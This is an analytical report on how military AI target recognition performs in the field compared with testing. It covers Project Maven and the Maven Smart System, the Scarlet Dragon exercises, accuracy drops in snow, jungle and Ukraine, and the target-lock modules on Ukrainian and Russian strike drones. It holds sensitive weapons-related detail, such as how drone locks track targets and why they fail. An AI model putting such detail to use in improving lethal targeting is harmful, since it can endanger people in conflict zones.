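A correction can also do harm that the average calibration error doesn't show. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes one that engineers fitted on one collection of chest X-rays and applied to another. At best it slightly reduced the average error, but it made the models more confident in their wrong answers in every combination of model and disease.

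Recalibrating the Air Force algorithm's confidence scores in the first setting would probably not have helped much in the second. If the algorithm was right nine times out of ten when it reported 90% confidence in the first setting, recalibration there would have left that score unchanged. Engineers would have needed labelled images from the new sensor to learn that the algorithm was now right only 25% of the time when it reported 90%. Even then, recalibration would have changed only the scores, and the same false missile detections would have stayed on the list.

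To reduce the errors themselves, the Air Force would have to retrain the algorithm on a wider range of images. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whose work Defense One cites, traces this kind of failure to training data with too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from a particular angle are much harder to get, so researchers increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have. Simpson did not say whether the Air Force tried this, or how the algorithm performed afterwards.

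## Project Maven's accuracy in US Army exercises

Project Maven is the US military's best-known program for finding targets with machine learning. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with closer to 60% for Maven's software, which dropped to about 30% in snow. Yet with Maven, about 20 people in an Army corps had matched an earlier targeting cell of more than 2,000. Both results can be true because "Maven" refers to both the recognition software and the much larger system in which soldiers use it.

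### Recognition software and the Maven Smart System

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017 and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Its first task was to recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on the algorithms until its employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor then persuaded Palantir, a data analysis company, to build a display that would put all the intelligence on one screen. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who published the accuracy figures and later wrote a book on Maven, recounted this history to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026).

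The display became the Maven Smart System (MSS). Its map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that soldiers must not strike in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Manson's 2024 article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Besides satellite and radar images, MSS can take in phone locations and social media posts. Soldiers also use it to send a proposed target up the chain of command for approval and then to a unit that can fire at it.

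Palantir is one of many suppliers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), confirmed that at least 21 companies had worked on MSS. The program sometimes gave several computer vision vendors the same task to compare their approaches, and soldiers can choose which algorithms to run. An accuracy figure for "Maven" could therefore describe one vendor's product, the best of several or an average.

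Project Maven's algorithms performed badly when the project first sent them to a base in Somalia. They examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered as the software found it in some frames and missed it in others. They also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The analysts tried again after the project sent someone who understood their work, and one algorithm eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had seen. But Manson told Hendrix that the technology was still "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

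Because detections flicker, an algorithm's score also depends heavily on whether testers count frames or trucks. If an algorithm finds a truck in 60% of frames and its misses are random, then at 30 frames a second it will almost certainly find the truck at least once within the first second. Its detection rate is then 60% per frame but close to 100% per truck.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

Maven's main tester was the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice. In 2020 it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on the corps' base. A Marine missile system then struck it. Passing the target digitally took 743 minutes (more than 12 hours), according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army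 teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that this first test "did not go especially well". With only one tank, in plain view, the test also couldn't measure how often the software would find tanks. It mainly showed that satellites, an algorithm and another service's missiles could work together.

By the fourth exercise, in October 2021, the corps was using optical and radar images from satellites, although Maven's software had originally been for video from aircraft (Wasserbly, 2021, *US Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' project aims to use AI, satellites for targeting*). This changed both the sensor and the viewing angle for the recognition algorithms, much like the change that made the Air Force's missile detector fail. The organisers planned to add new partners and ideas every 90 days. In early 2023 the Space Force and NATO allies took part,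 and a B-52 bomber dropped live weapons on a training target. The corps had completed at least ten rounds by August 2024.

Each exercise started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds. Soldiers practised the whole targeting process: finding and identifying possible targets, locating them, removing those they could not lawfully strike, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing.

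Probasco describes the exercises as operational tests within the development process. But company engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the system and noting what frustrated them. A unit without that help might do worse, so the exercises may have given optimistic results, as developmental tests with expert operators tend to. However, Palantir engineers also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad, so their help was part of how the corps worked outside exercises too.

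General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps in the early rounds, judged progress more by how efficient targeting had become than by technical milestones. This may be why the Army has said much more in public about the speed of targeting in Scarlet Dragon than about target recognition.

### What the 84, 60 and 30% figures measure

The figures come from Manson's article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Bloomberg Businessweek published on 28 February 2024. They probably originated with the 18th Airborne Corps, which had given Manson an unclassified demonstration of MSS. If so, they deserve some trust, because the corps had championed Maven and had little reason to make it look worse than its soldiers.

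| | Soldiers | Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Tank correctly identified, overall | 84% | About 60% |
| Tank correctly identified in snow | No figure | About 30% |
| Developmental test score | Not applicable | No figure |

The last row shows the main limitation. The published figures compare Maven with people, and its performance in snow with its overall performance. None compare its performance in testing and in the field, so any claim that it did worse in the field is an inference.

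Maven is a plausible example of a system that performed worse in the field than in testing. Its training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. If the developers tested it on similar desert images, they probably got a higher score than soldiers later saw in snow. But if they had already tested it in snow and got 30%, the exercises only confirmed that result. The program hired the company MORSE to test the software continuously, so scores from development very likely exist.

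Without a snow score for soldiers, it is also hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the software. If the soldiers' score also fell by 30 points, to 54%, Maven would have been 24 points behind them in snow, the same gap as overall. The main problem would then have been that the images showed less of the tank.

The 60% may also be an average that includes snow rather than a clear-weather score. If so, Maven must have done better than 60% in other weather. For example, if a fifth of the images were snowy and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% of the rest right to average 60%.

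The score apparently covers several kinds of imagery, with no breakdown by sensor. Radar works through cloud and ordinary cameras don't, so an average of 60% could come from 80% on one sensor and 40% on another. Accounts of the article also differ on whether the figures are for tanks or for objects in general.

The meaning of "correctly identified" is also unclear. Maven may have found and correctly labelled 60% of all the tanks in the images, or correctly labelled 60% of the tanks it found. The figure could also be its precision, the share of objects it labelled as tanks that really were tanks.

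If either of the first two readings is right, the figures leave out false alarms. In the Army's comparison at Fort Belvoir in the 1990s, machines found as many targets as people did but raised 35 times as many false alarms. Maven could therefore have been much further behind the soldiers than its 60% and their 84% suggest.

The figures also come without a sample size. If Maven recognised 3 tanks out of 10 in snow, for example, its true recognition rate in snow could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, and the snow might have made almost no difference.

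It is unclear which version of the software the figures describe. The corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles, so that version may have been out of date by the time the article appeared. If the developers have kept up that pace, they have completed about 11 more cycles since.

### Adjusting the algorithms to the weather

Probasco gives no accuracy scores but reports that soldiers noticed a recognition algorithm's performance had declined as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could be improved, and the developers quickly adjusted it to perform better across different weather conditions.

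The 90-day cycle made this possible. In each cycle, the developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the developers used the soldiers' feedback for the next version. The Army was much slower with Patriot, where the Pentagon's test office repeated some recommendations for years.

The account doesn't specify how large the improvement was or whether the weather it mentions was snow, so it isn't evidence that the 30% figure has risen. It also relies mainly on people who built or used the system. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps had a formal agreement with the researchers and supplied data.

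Retraining on enough labelled winter images can teach an algorithm to recognise a tank that is still visible against snow. If snow covers the tank or a blizzard hides it from the camera, retraining cannot restore the missing detail, though a different sensor might. If there is no snow during a 90-day cycle, the developers would need images from elsewhere.

Some soldiers simply switched an algorithm off when they saw its accuracy drop. Probasco calls this "justified skepticism". Switching it off limits the harm from false alarms, which soldiers can see on the screen. It works less well for missed tanks, because an analyst who relies on the yellow boxes may never look where a box should have appeared.

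Switching off the software can also distort its accuracy statistics. If the Army records accuracy only while an algorithm is running, the average will leave out the conditions in which soldiers trust it least and so switch it off.

### Why targeting became faster anyway

By August 2024 soldiers could complete the target pass in under one minute, down from 743 minutes, according to Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, whose remarks Army Times reported. Most of the original delay was probably in moving data between people and systems, since software doesn't take 12 hours to find a tank in a satellite image. Better recognition therefore can't explain most of the gain.

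Before MSS, the Army staff who coordinate artillery fire had no easy access to satellite images, and they requested permission and matched weapons to targets by hand. MSS put these steps into one digital process, which saves time on every target, including those a person found without help from the algorithms.

Recognition software can also save time by narrowing the search, even if it misses many targets. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 small satellite images, 100 of which show a tank. The analyst takes 30 seconds per image and recognises 84% of the tanks. The software finds either 60% of the tanks, as Maven may have done overall, or 30%, as in snow. It raises false alarms on 1% of the images without tanks, except in the last row, where the rate is 10%. The analyst checks only the images the software flags. All the figures except the three recognition rates are invented.

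| | Images to check | Time needed | Tanks confirmed | Tanks confirmed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 10,000 | 83 hours | 84 | 1 |
| Software finds 60% | 159 | 80 minutes | 50 | 38 |
| Software finds 30% | 129 | 65 minutes | 25 | 23 |
| Software finds 30%, more false alarms | 1,020 | 8.5 hours | 25 | 3 |

Even when the software finds only 30% of the tanks, the analyst confirms them 23 times as fast as without it. However, 75 of the 100 tanks go unconfirmed, compared with 16 when an analyst works for 83 hours without the software. The missing false alarm rate matters because, as the last row shows, ten times as many false alarms would remove most of the gain in speed, even though the software would find the same number of tanks.

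Other data can reveal some of the tanks that the recognition software misses. If radio intercepts or other sources independently reveal half of the tanks, MSS as a whole would show 80% of them when the software finds 60%, and 65% when it finds 30%. In practice the sources may not be independent, since a well-hidden tank crew may also stay off the radio. Manson similarly told Hendrix that in the war in Ukraine, Maven's technology "still wasn't good enough" but MSS was very helpful.

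The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 also concerns the whole system. The 2,000 were the staff behind the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the corps' result to 2022. Neither CSET study specifies what the corps had to match, such as the number of targets per day or the share that were correct. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war and with much older computers. The result is good evidence that MSS saves a great deal of labour, but not that its recognition software is accurate.

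Bloomberg's article also includes a more modest estimate, from a senior targeting officer who expected to be able to decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. The corps' leaders wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Some of the speed comes from taking people out of the process. The corps described people as originally involved at six points in a decision. Based on reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson told Hendrix that with MSS, computers replaced people at three of those points and left them supervising at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

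### Use in 2025 and 2026

Maven has since spread far beyond the 18th Airborne Corps. About 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day) during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

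The number of strikes doesn't show how many targets the software identified correctly, or how many came from its recognition algorithms. Some targets may have been fixed sites that the US military had known about for years. The number also doesn't show how many mistakes people caught before a strike.

MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson in an interview with GZERO Media (2026). This increase isn't evidence of better recognition, because faster handling of reports and other text could produce it on its own. Manson warned that the process was becoming so fast that people were losing the ability to cross-check it. If the share of wrong targets stayed the same, people would have five times as many errors to catch each day.

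## Maven algorithms in new regions and on drones

Project Maven's founders had a possible war with China in mind, but they trained their first algorithms mainly on drone video from the Middle East, because that was where American drones were flying. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 history *Project Maven*, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used the software in the Philippines, and to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine, where it later partly recovered.

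### The first deployment

In their first deployment, in December 2017, Maven's algorithms looked for people, cars and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said the area had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than some of the training video. The algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team updated the software six times in that period. Shanahan thought the first five days of any deployment were essential for adapting the algorithm.

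The article places this trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, while Manson places the first deployment in Somalia. They may be the same deployment, since Somalia would fit Shanahan's description and officials may have wanted to hide the location.

If so, the 80% is hard to reconcile with what analysts in Somalia experienced. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after it had started to help them. Both figures could be right if they measure different things. For example, if a video shows 100 people and vehicles, the software might label 80 of them correctly and also draw 100 boxes around rocks and bushes. Its detection rate would be 80%, but its precision would be only 44% (80 of 180).

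The team also reached the 80% after updating the software six times for one area. If the team tested the software on video of the same places used for the updates, the software may partly have learned those places' bushes and buildings, much as algorithms trained on MSTAR's radar images can learn the ground around each vehicle.

The early algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the developers had adapted models that originally recognised things such as bridal veils and the tiers of a wedding cake. This may explain the school bus, which is more likely to be a category in a collection of everyday photographs than in a list of military targets.

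The software could also be much faster than people. As US forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. That was a success, but one video isn't enough to estimate how often the software would miss a shepherd or mark a bush as a person.

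### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

In Afghanistan, some of Maven's models had a success rate of 70%. In the Philippines, where the background was dense green vegetation rather than dry earth, their success rate was only 30%, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. The drop therefore had at least two possible causes, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

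More training images would not necessarily have helped the software in jungle if they all showed desert. Allen (2017) reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Allen explained that the software needed such large sets to cope with different altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions.

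This is one of the clearest comparisons in Maven's history because it seems to cover the same models and the same measure in two places. The 70% also came from the field, so the comparison shows how much performance depended on the region, but not how far it fell below developers' measurements before deployment.

If "success rate" means precision, the whole drop could have come from real targets being rarer relative to other objects. Precision falls from 70% to 30% if they become about five times rarer, even if the software tells the two apart as well as before. This could happen if the jungle hid most people from the camera. But Manson said the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything" there, which suggests that the software itself did worse.

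### Ukraine in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters that had tested Maven in exercises, was already in Wiesbaden, Germany. It used the Maven Smart System to look for Russian forces, but the algorithms quickly failed, Manson said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). They struggled to recognise tanks, especially in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Bloomberg had also published a figure of 30% in snow in 2024, but both reports may draw on the same data, so the match does not confirm either figure.

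The software also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so the corps couldn't use it to check whether a strike had worked. Counting wrecks as tanks makes the enemy's force look larger than it is and can lead commanders to fire a second missile at a destroyed target.

Part of the trouble came from the network rather than from recognition. The system often took eight seconds to load because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times, and some of it could get lost on the way. Manson described this in Fresh Air's *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026), a radio episode that opens with an interview about the book. A soldier watching the map cannot tell a detection lost in the network from a tank the algorithm missed.

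To repair the algorithms, the military needed pictures of what they were missing, so it directed more satellites at Ukraine and photographed Russian equipment, including the long line of tanks on the road to Kyiv. It sent the images to the United States, where people had to label the vehicles before the companies that supplied the algorithms could retrain them. Staff called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better versions and had algorithms retrained overnight, as Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*.

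Retraining a network can take one night, but people must first collect the images and label them accurately. A single algorithm might need 10,000 of them. At one minute per image, a made-up figure, labelling would take 167 hours, or about one working day for 20 people. If the images showed tanks in snow, they would have to repeat the work for another type of vehicle, or for the same tanks after the snow melted.

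The column near Kyiv was a convenient sample because it put many tanks in plain view, but it may also have been a biased one. A network trained mainly on tanks lined up on a road may be worse at recognizing a tank parked under trees, and could even learn to treat the road as a sign of a tank. There is no report that this happened, but checking would have required labelled pictures of dispersed vehicles.

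### How much the repair achieved

Manson told The Wire China that detection scores "started to come back up" after the retraining, but she did not say by how much. The public figures are for "points of interest", the American term for possible targets that the corps passed to the Ukrainians. By May 2022 the corps was passing them on frequently, and Kraus reports 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

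These numbers show that the whole system had become useful, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithms. The engineers had also worked on the network, people checked the detections, and MSS used intelligence other than images. The melting of the snow may also have helped, because by May the algorithms no longer had to find tanks in it.

False alarms remained a serious problem. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area of 27 square kilometres would contain 270 false detections, as many as the points of interest the corps passed on during its busiest day. People or other data must have filtered out nearly all of the false detections, and this must have taken time.

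The way the algorithms were chosen may also have inflated their test scores. In 2021 and 2022 the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. It isn't clear how it chose them, but picking the highest scorers on a small test favours lucky ones. If 1,500 algorithms were each right 60% of the time in the long run, and a team tested each on 100 randomly chosen images, the best two dozen would average about 72% by luck alone. They would then fall back to 60% on new images, even if those images were no harder. A second test with fresh images would reveal this drop.

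The repair also took time that an army may not have. Going by Kraus's dates, the early technical difficulties took up to about three months to resolve. The battle for Kyiv lasted less than six weeks, so even a one-month repair would have taken most of that time. Manson thinks having algorithms ready for the local terrain and the enemy's equipment matters most in the opening days of a war. An army could prepare by collecting images of likely battlefields in every season, but it would still have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles or of tanks without turrets.

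### What the percentages can and cannot show

| Place and time | Reported figure | Description of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| First deployment, after a few days (December 2017) | About 60% | Objects identified correctly |
| First deployment, after six updates (December 2017) | About 80% | Objects identified correctly |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Success rate |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Success rate or accuracy |
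| Ukraine, before retraining (2022) | 10% to 30% | Detection score |
| Ukraine, after retraining (2022) | No figure | Detection score |

The table's entries can't be ranked against each other because their descriptions differ and none includes a sample size. Comparing the 80% in 2017 with the 10% in Ukraine would mix different algorithms, sensors and targets, so the drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines is more informative.

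All the figures also depend on labels, which were hard to produce from the start. Maven's team initially had access to several years of old video, but it was stored in cupboards and didn't work with current systems. The team then asked volunteers from the armed forces to label new images. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial companies did the job with varying success. Labelling is still difficult, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for it.

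Developers use labels both to train an algorithm and to score it, so bad labels harm both the training and the scoring. If an algorithm is right about 90% of objects but the labels are right about only 80%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the algorithm will match the label about 72% of the time. Its developers would then record a score of 72% and might try to fix software that was more accurate than its score indicated.

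Errors in the labels can also make a test score too high. If the people labelling the images miss every vehicle under camouflage netting, the software can miss them too without lowering its score. Detecting one would lower the score, because it would count as a false alarm.

Most of the drop in the Philippines was probably real, not a result of bad labels. People under trees are harder to label than people on open ground, so the labels there may well have been worse. But if the algorithm had really been right 70% of the time in both places, about 57% of the labels in the Philippines would have had to be wrong to bring its score down to 30%, which is possible but unlikely.

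Maven's team had difficulty judging the algorithms because nobody had measured how well people did the same task. Without that measurement, it is unclear how much of the drop in the jungle was due to the software and how much to trees hiding the targets. Maven's score in snow has the same problem. Bloomberg's later figure of 84% for soldiers doesn't resolve this because it isn't broken down by region.

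Some of Maven's developers replied that comparing algorithms with people was unfair, since software can search far more territory than any analyst, and a person can then check the results. That can justify using an algorithm that is less accurate than an analyst, but a commander still needs to know how many targets it misses and how many of its false alarms the person catches.

There may also have been few test results to compare with performance in the field. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt, that Drew Cukor, who ran the project, pushed the military to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars". He argued that AI would improve only if soldiers used it on the battlefield before it was reliable. On this view, a poor result in the Philippines or Ukraine showed what to fix. But it also means that in these deployments, combat and other live operations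 partly replaced the tests that could have predicted those results.

Nearly all the regional figures come from Manson, through the book, interviews or reviews, so their repetition in many outlets doesn't make them more certain. They are still fairly credible, because Manson interviewed hundreds of people, including many who had built or used Maven, and those people had little reason to invent scores this low. Kraus suggests that insiders may sometimes have given Manson a selective view of the project, but that would more likely have hidden failures than created them.

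Reported findings on the US strike on an Iranian girls' school on 28 February 2026 include outdated target data and overreliance on AI (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026; Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Neither source attributes the strike to image recognition, so it is not evidence on whether target recognition performed worse in the field than in testing.

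### Recognising ships from drones and boats

In a war over Taiwan, China would probably jam the links between American drones and their operators, so the Pentagon wants drones that can find ships on their own. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels and train Maven's algorithms on them. It wanted to avoid repeating the mistake with the jungle and the snow by gathering data from the right place before a war.

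The team had trouble getting data for a submarine-hunting algorithm because the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol planes were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually provided the data. The team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from other sources, including port cameras, infrared systems, warships, buoys and dhows (traditional sailing boats).

In the summer of 2025, officials showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a Maven algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Hendrix's interview with Manson, they did this in video demonstrations. These did not show how often the algorithm succeeded, and a presenter can choose a clip in which the software works. Manson told Bateman that it recognised the destroyer only "sometimes". A destroyer is also an easier target than a tank at the edge of a wood, because it is large,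 has a distinctive shape and is often seen against open water.

Results on the drones themselves were worse. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on them. She told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. Some of the reasons were organisational. Engineers had to fit the algorithms to many different types of drone, and the algorithms arrived late. Several manufacturers also preferred their own software, although Manson understands they had trained it on less data.

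These delays shouldn't count as recognition errors, because an algorithm that never gets onto a drone has no field accuracy. The delays do help explain why a good demonstration may not lead to a useful weapon. If a manufacturer installs its own software instead, the demonstration is no evidence of how well that weapon will recognise ships.

Some boats have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on its lens can make the software lose track of a ship. Training on clean pictures would not prepare an algorithm for this, and no algorithm can recognize a ship that the drop hides completely. A second lens is a better remedy than changing the training pictures. If spray blocks each lens 10% of the time, independently, both are blocked only 1% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a large wave can cover both at once.

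The military may accept more recognition errors at sea than on land. Manson heard the argument that in a war, the United States could declare part of the sea a combat zone and give civilian ships time to leave. Drones could then attack whatever they found there, even if the software couldn't tell one ship from another or sometimes lost track of its target.

This would raise precision by changing the base rate instead of the software. A drone that attacks every ship it detects, without telling one kind from another, will be right 95% of the time if 95 of the 100 ships in the zone are hostile, but wrong 95% of the time if fishing boats and freighters have stayed and only 5 of the 100 are hostile. The plan therefore depends on accurate information about which ships have left, which the drone's camera cannot provide.

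Two secret weapons could eventually use such software: Goalkeeper, an attack drone that can take off from a ship, and Whiplash, a jet ski carrying explosives. The CIA took early versions of both to the region around Ukraine to test them, and one jet ski washed up in Turkey. In March 2026 Manson told Bateman that neither weapon was quite ready.

Such weapons would still pose some dangers even with better recognition. In one test, a control failure accidentally switched an autonomous boat to autonomous mode while another boat was towing it, and it turned and threw the other boat's captain into the water. A drone that worked as intended would also put American crews in a combat zone at risk if its software could recognise a ship but not whose ship it was.

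## Target lock modules on Ukrainian strike drones

Target lock software follows a target that a pilot has already chosen and steers the drone towards it. This is easier than finding and labelling targets without help, as Project Maven's software had to do. Ukrainian companies sell target lock as a small module for cheap attack drones, so that a drone can finish its attack after Russian jamming has cut its radio link. One module, TFL-1, reportedly hit in all of its first ten trial launches but in only about half of another unit's first 20 combat strikes.

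### How a target lock works

Most of these modules go on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. The pilot flies as usual until the target appears on the screen, then places a marker on it and flips a switch to lock on. The software stores the marked part of the picture. In each new frame, many times a second, it compares nearby patches with the stored one and takes the closest match as the target's new position.

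The drone also has to fly to the target, which is a separate task. The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1, demonstrated the module to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One algorithm followed a moving truck, another controlled the flight, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025.

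The camera and computer are both on board, so the attack can continue without a radio link. The software takes over only for the final approach. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that TFL-1 steers the last 500 metres, and Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 metres for such systems. With some modules, the pilot can make small corrections until the link is lost, but after that nobody can redirect a drone that has started to follow the wrong object.

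### Following an object and recognising one

With a simple target lock, the pilot detects and classifies the target, and the lock follows whatever the pilot marks. It doesn't need any information about tanks and would follow a haystack equally well. If the pilot marks an inflatable decoy and the drone hits it, the lock has worked correctly.

Other software recognises a class of target by itself. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a kit that detects targets such as infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, and then locks on to them. Such software can have the same problems as Maven's, including false alarms where real targets are rare.

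Many modules combine the two. Velhan, citing Le Monde, reported in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (November 2025) that TFL-1 has three modes, one for manual tracking, one for AI targeting and one that uses a neural network on armoured vehicles. A tester at The Fourth Law told NPR that the network had learned to recognise vehicles from hours of combat footage, but that a person always selects the target. In 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters about a similar system trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. When Mex set the marker from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusted to the car.

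With this help, the pilot only has to mark the target roughly, but the lock also depends on training data. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense that developers often train their models for one sector of the front and one type of drone, and that even the type of camera matters. A module could therefore perform worse when it is moved to another sector, even with the same pilot.

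### Why locks fail

A lock works best when the target looks different from everything around it. A dark truck on a pale road gives the software one clear match, but a green truck beside a green hedge gives it several that are almost equally good, and random noise in the picture may decide which one it follows. Smoke and fog reduce the contrast or hide the target completely. The software can also switch to a similar object. If a car disappears behind a tree for a second and two cars come out, the software may follow the wrong one.

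The target also grows in the picture as the drone approaches. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes ten seconds to get from 400 metres away to 200, and the target doubles in width. Between 20 metres and 10, it doubles in half a second. The software therefore has to keep replacing its stored patch with a newer one, and each replacement can introduce a small error. If the patch is slightly off, it includes a little of the road, and the next one may include more, until the drone is following the road.

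Cheap cameras make all of this worse because they can leave the module very little detail to store or compare. For example, a camera with a picture 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view takes in a strip 1,000 metres wide at a distance of 500 metres. Each pixel then covers about 1.6 metres, so a 7-metre tank seen from the side is only four or five pixels long.

Published recognition ranges differ. CSIS reported that drones recognised targets from 1 km away on average in combat and from up to 2 km in the best conditions. Two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Better cameras may explain the longer ranges, or the manufacturers who talked to CSIS may have described their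 best results.

A drone can keep a perfect lock on a turning car and still miss because it cannot turn tightly enough. The same manufacturer reported homing problems with moving targets, which could come from either the tracking or the steering.

### The Lancet's missing box

Russia used a target lock before Ukraine used one widely. In autumn 2023, videos of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can search or wait before it strikes), began to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". In a video from late January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software may have lost the vehicle because the picture changes fastest just before impact, but the video doesn't show whether this happened.

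In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that no Lancet video from the previous two weeks or so showed the box, and concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reports that three drone specialists, when asked, all thought this probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

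The evidence is weak because Russian units choose which videos to post, and two weeks of videos is a small sample. It is also unclear whether the box ever guided the drone or only highlighted the target for the operator. Even if Russia removed the box from the display, any guidance may have continued without it.

According to the same article, neither side's AI drones had made a measurable impact after more than four months at the front. These included the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that was supposed to find targets by itself. This assessment is good evidence that the drones had not transformed the war, but weak evidence about how often they hit. Nobody had published the number of attempts and hits, and a small number of drones would hardly have changed the course of the fighting even if most of them hit.

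The Lancet's lock later returned. By the end of 2024, its problems seemed to have been solved and about a third of attacks used it, according to *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, Euromaidan Press' summary of another report by Hambling. If operators choose when to use the lock, they probably use it on targets that stand out, which would make it look more reliable than if they used it in every attack.

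Debris from a Lancet drone reportedly guided by AI fell in central Kyiv in 2026. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* reports that Oleksii Hetman, a retired Ukrainian major, said on the broadcaster Kyiv 24 that such drones carry a stored image of an object and search for it with their cameras. This would go beyond following an object that an operator has just marked. The debris does not show whether the drone found its target.

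### The forecast of 80%

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. The official blamed mainly jamming and predicted that AI could raise the hit rate to around 80%. The Christian Science Monitor included these figures in *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story it republished that autumn. The 80% was a forecast, not a test result, so a lower hit rate in combat would not show that a module had done worse than in its tests.

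By then the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its targeting software to drone manufacturers. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, could name three tanks that the software had definitely helped destroy, along with many supply targets. Nobody has published how many of the drones flew or what they attacked, so these figures don't give a hit rate either. Vovchuk said crews could not always confirm strikes because of heavy jamming around the most valuable targets. The count may therefore omit some hits, especially those made under heavy jamming, the condition for which the company designed the software.

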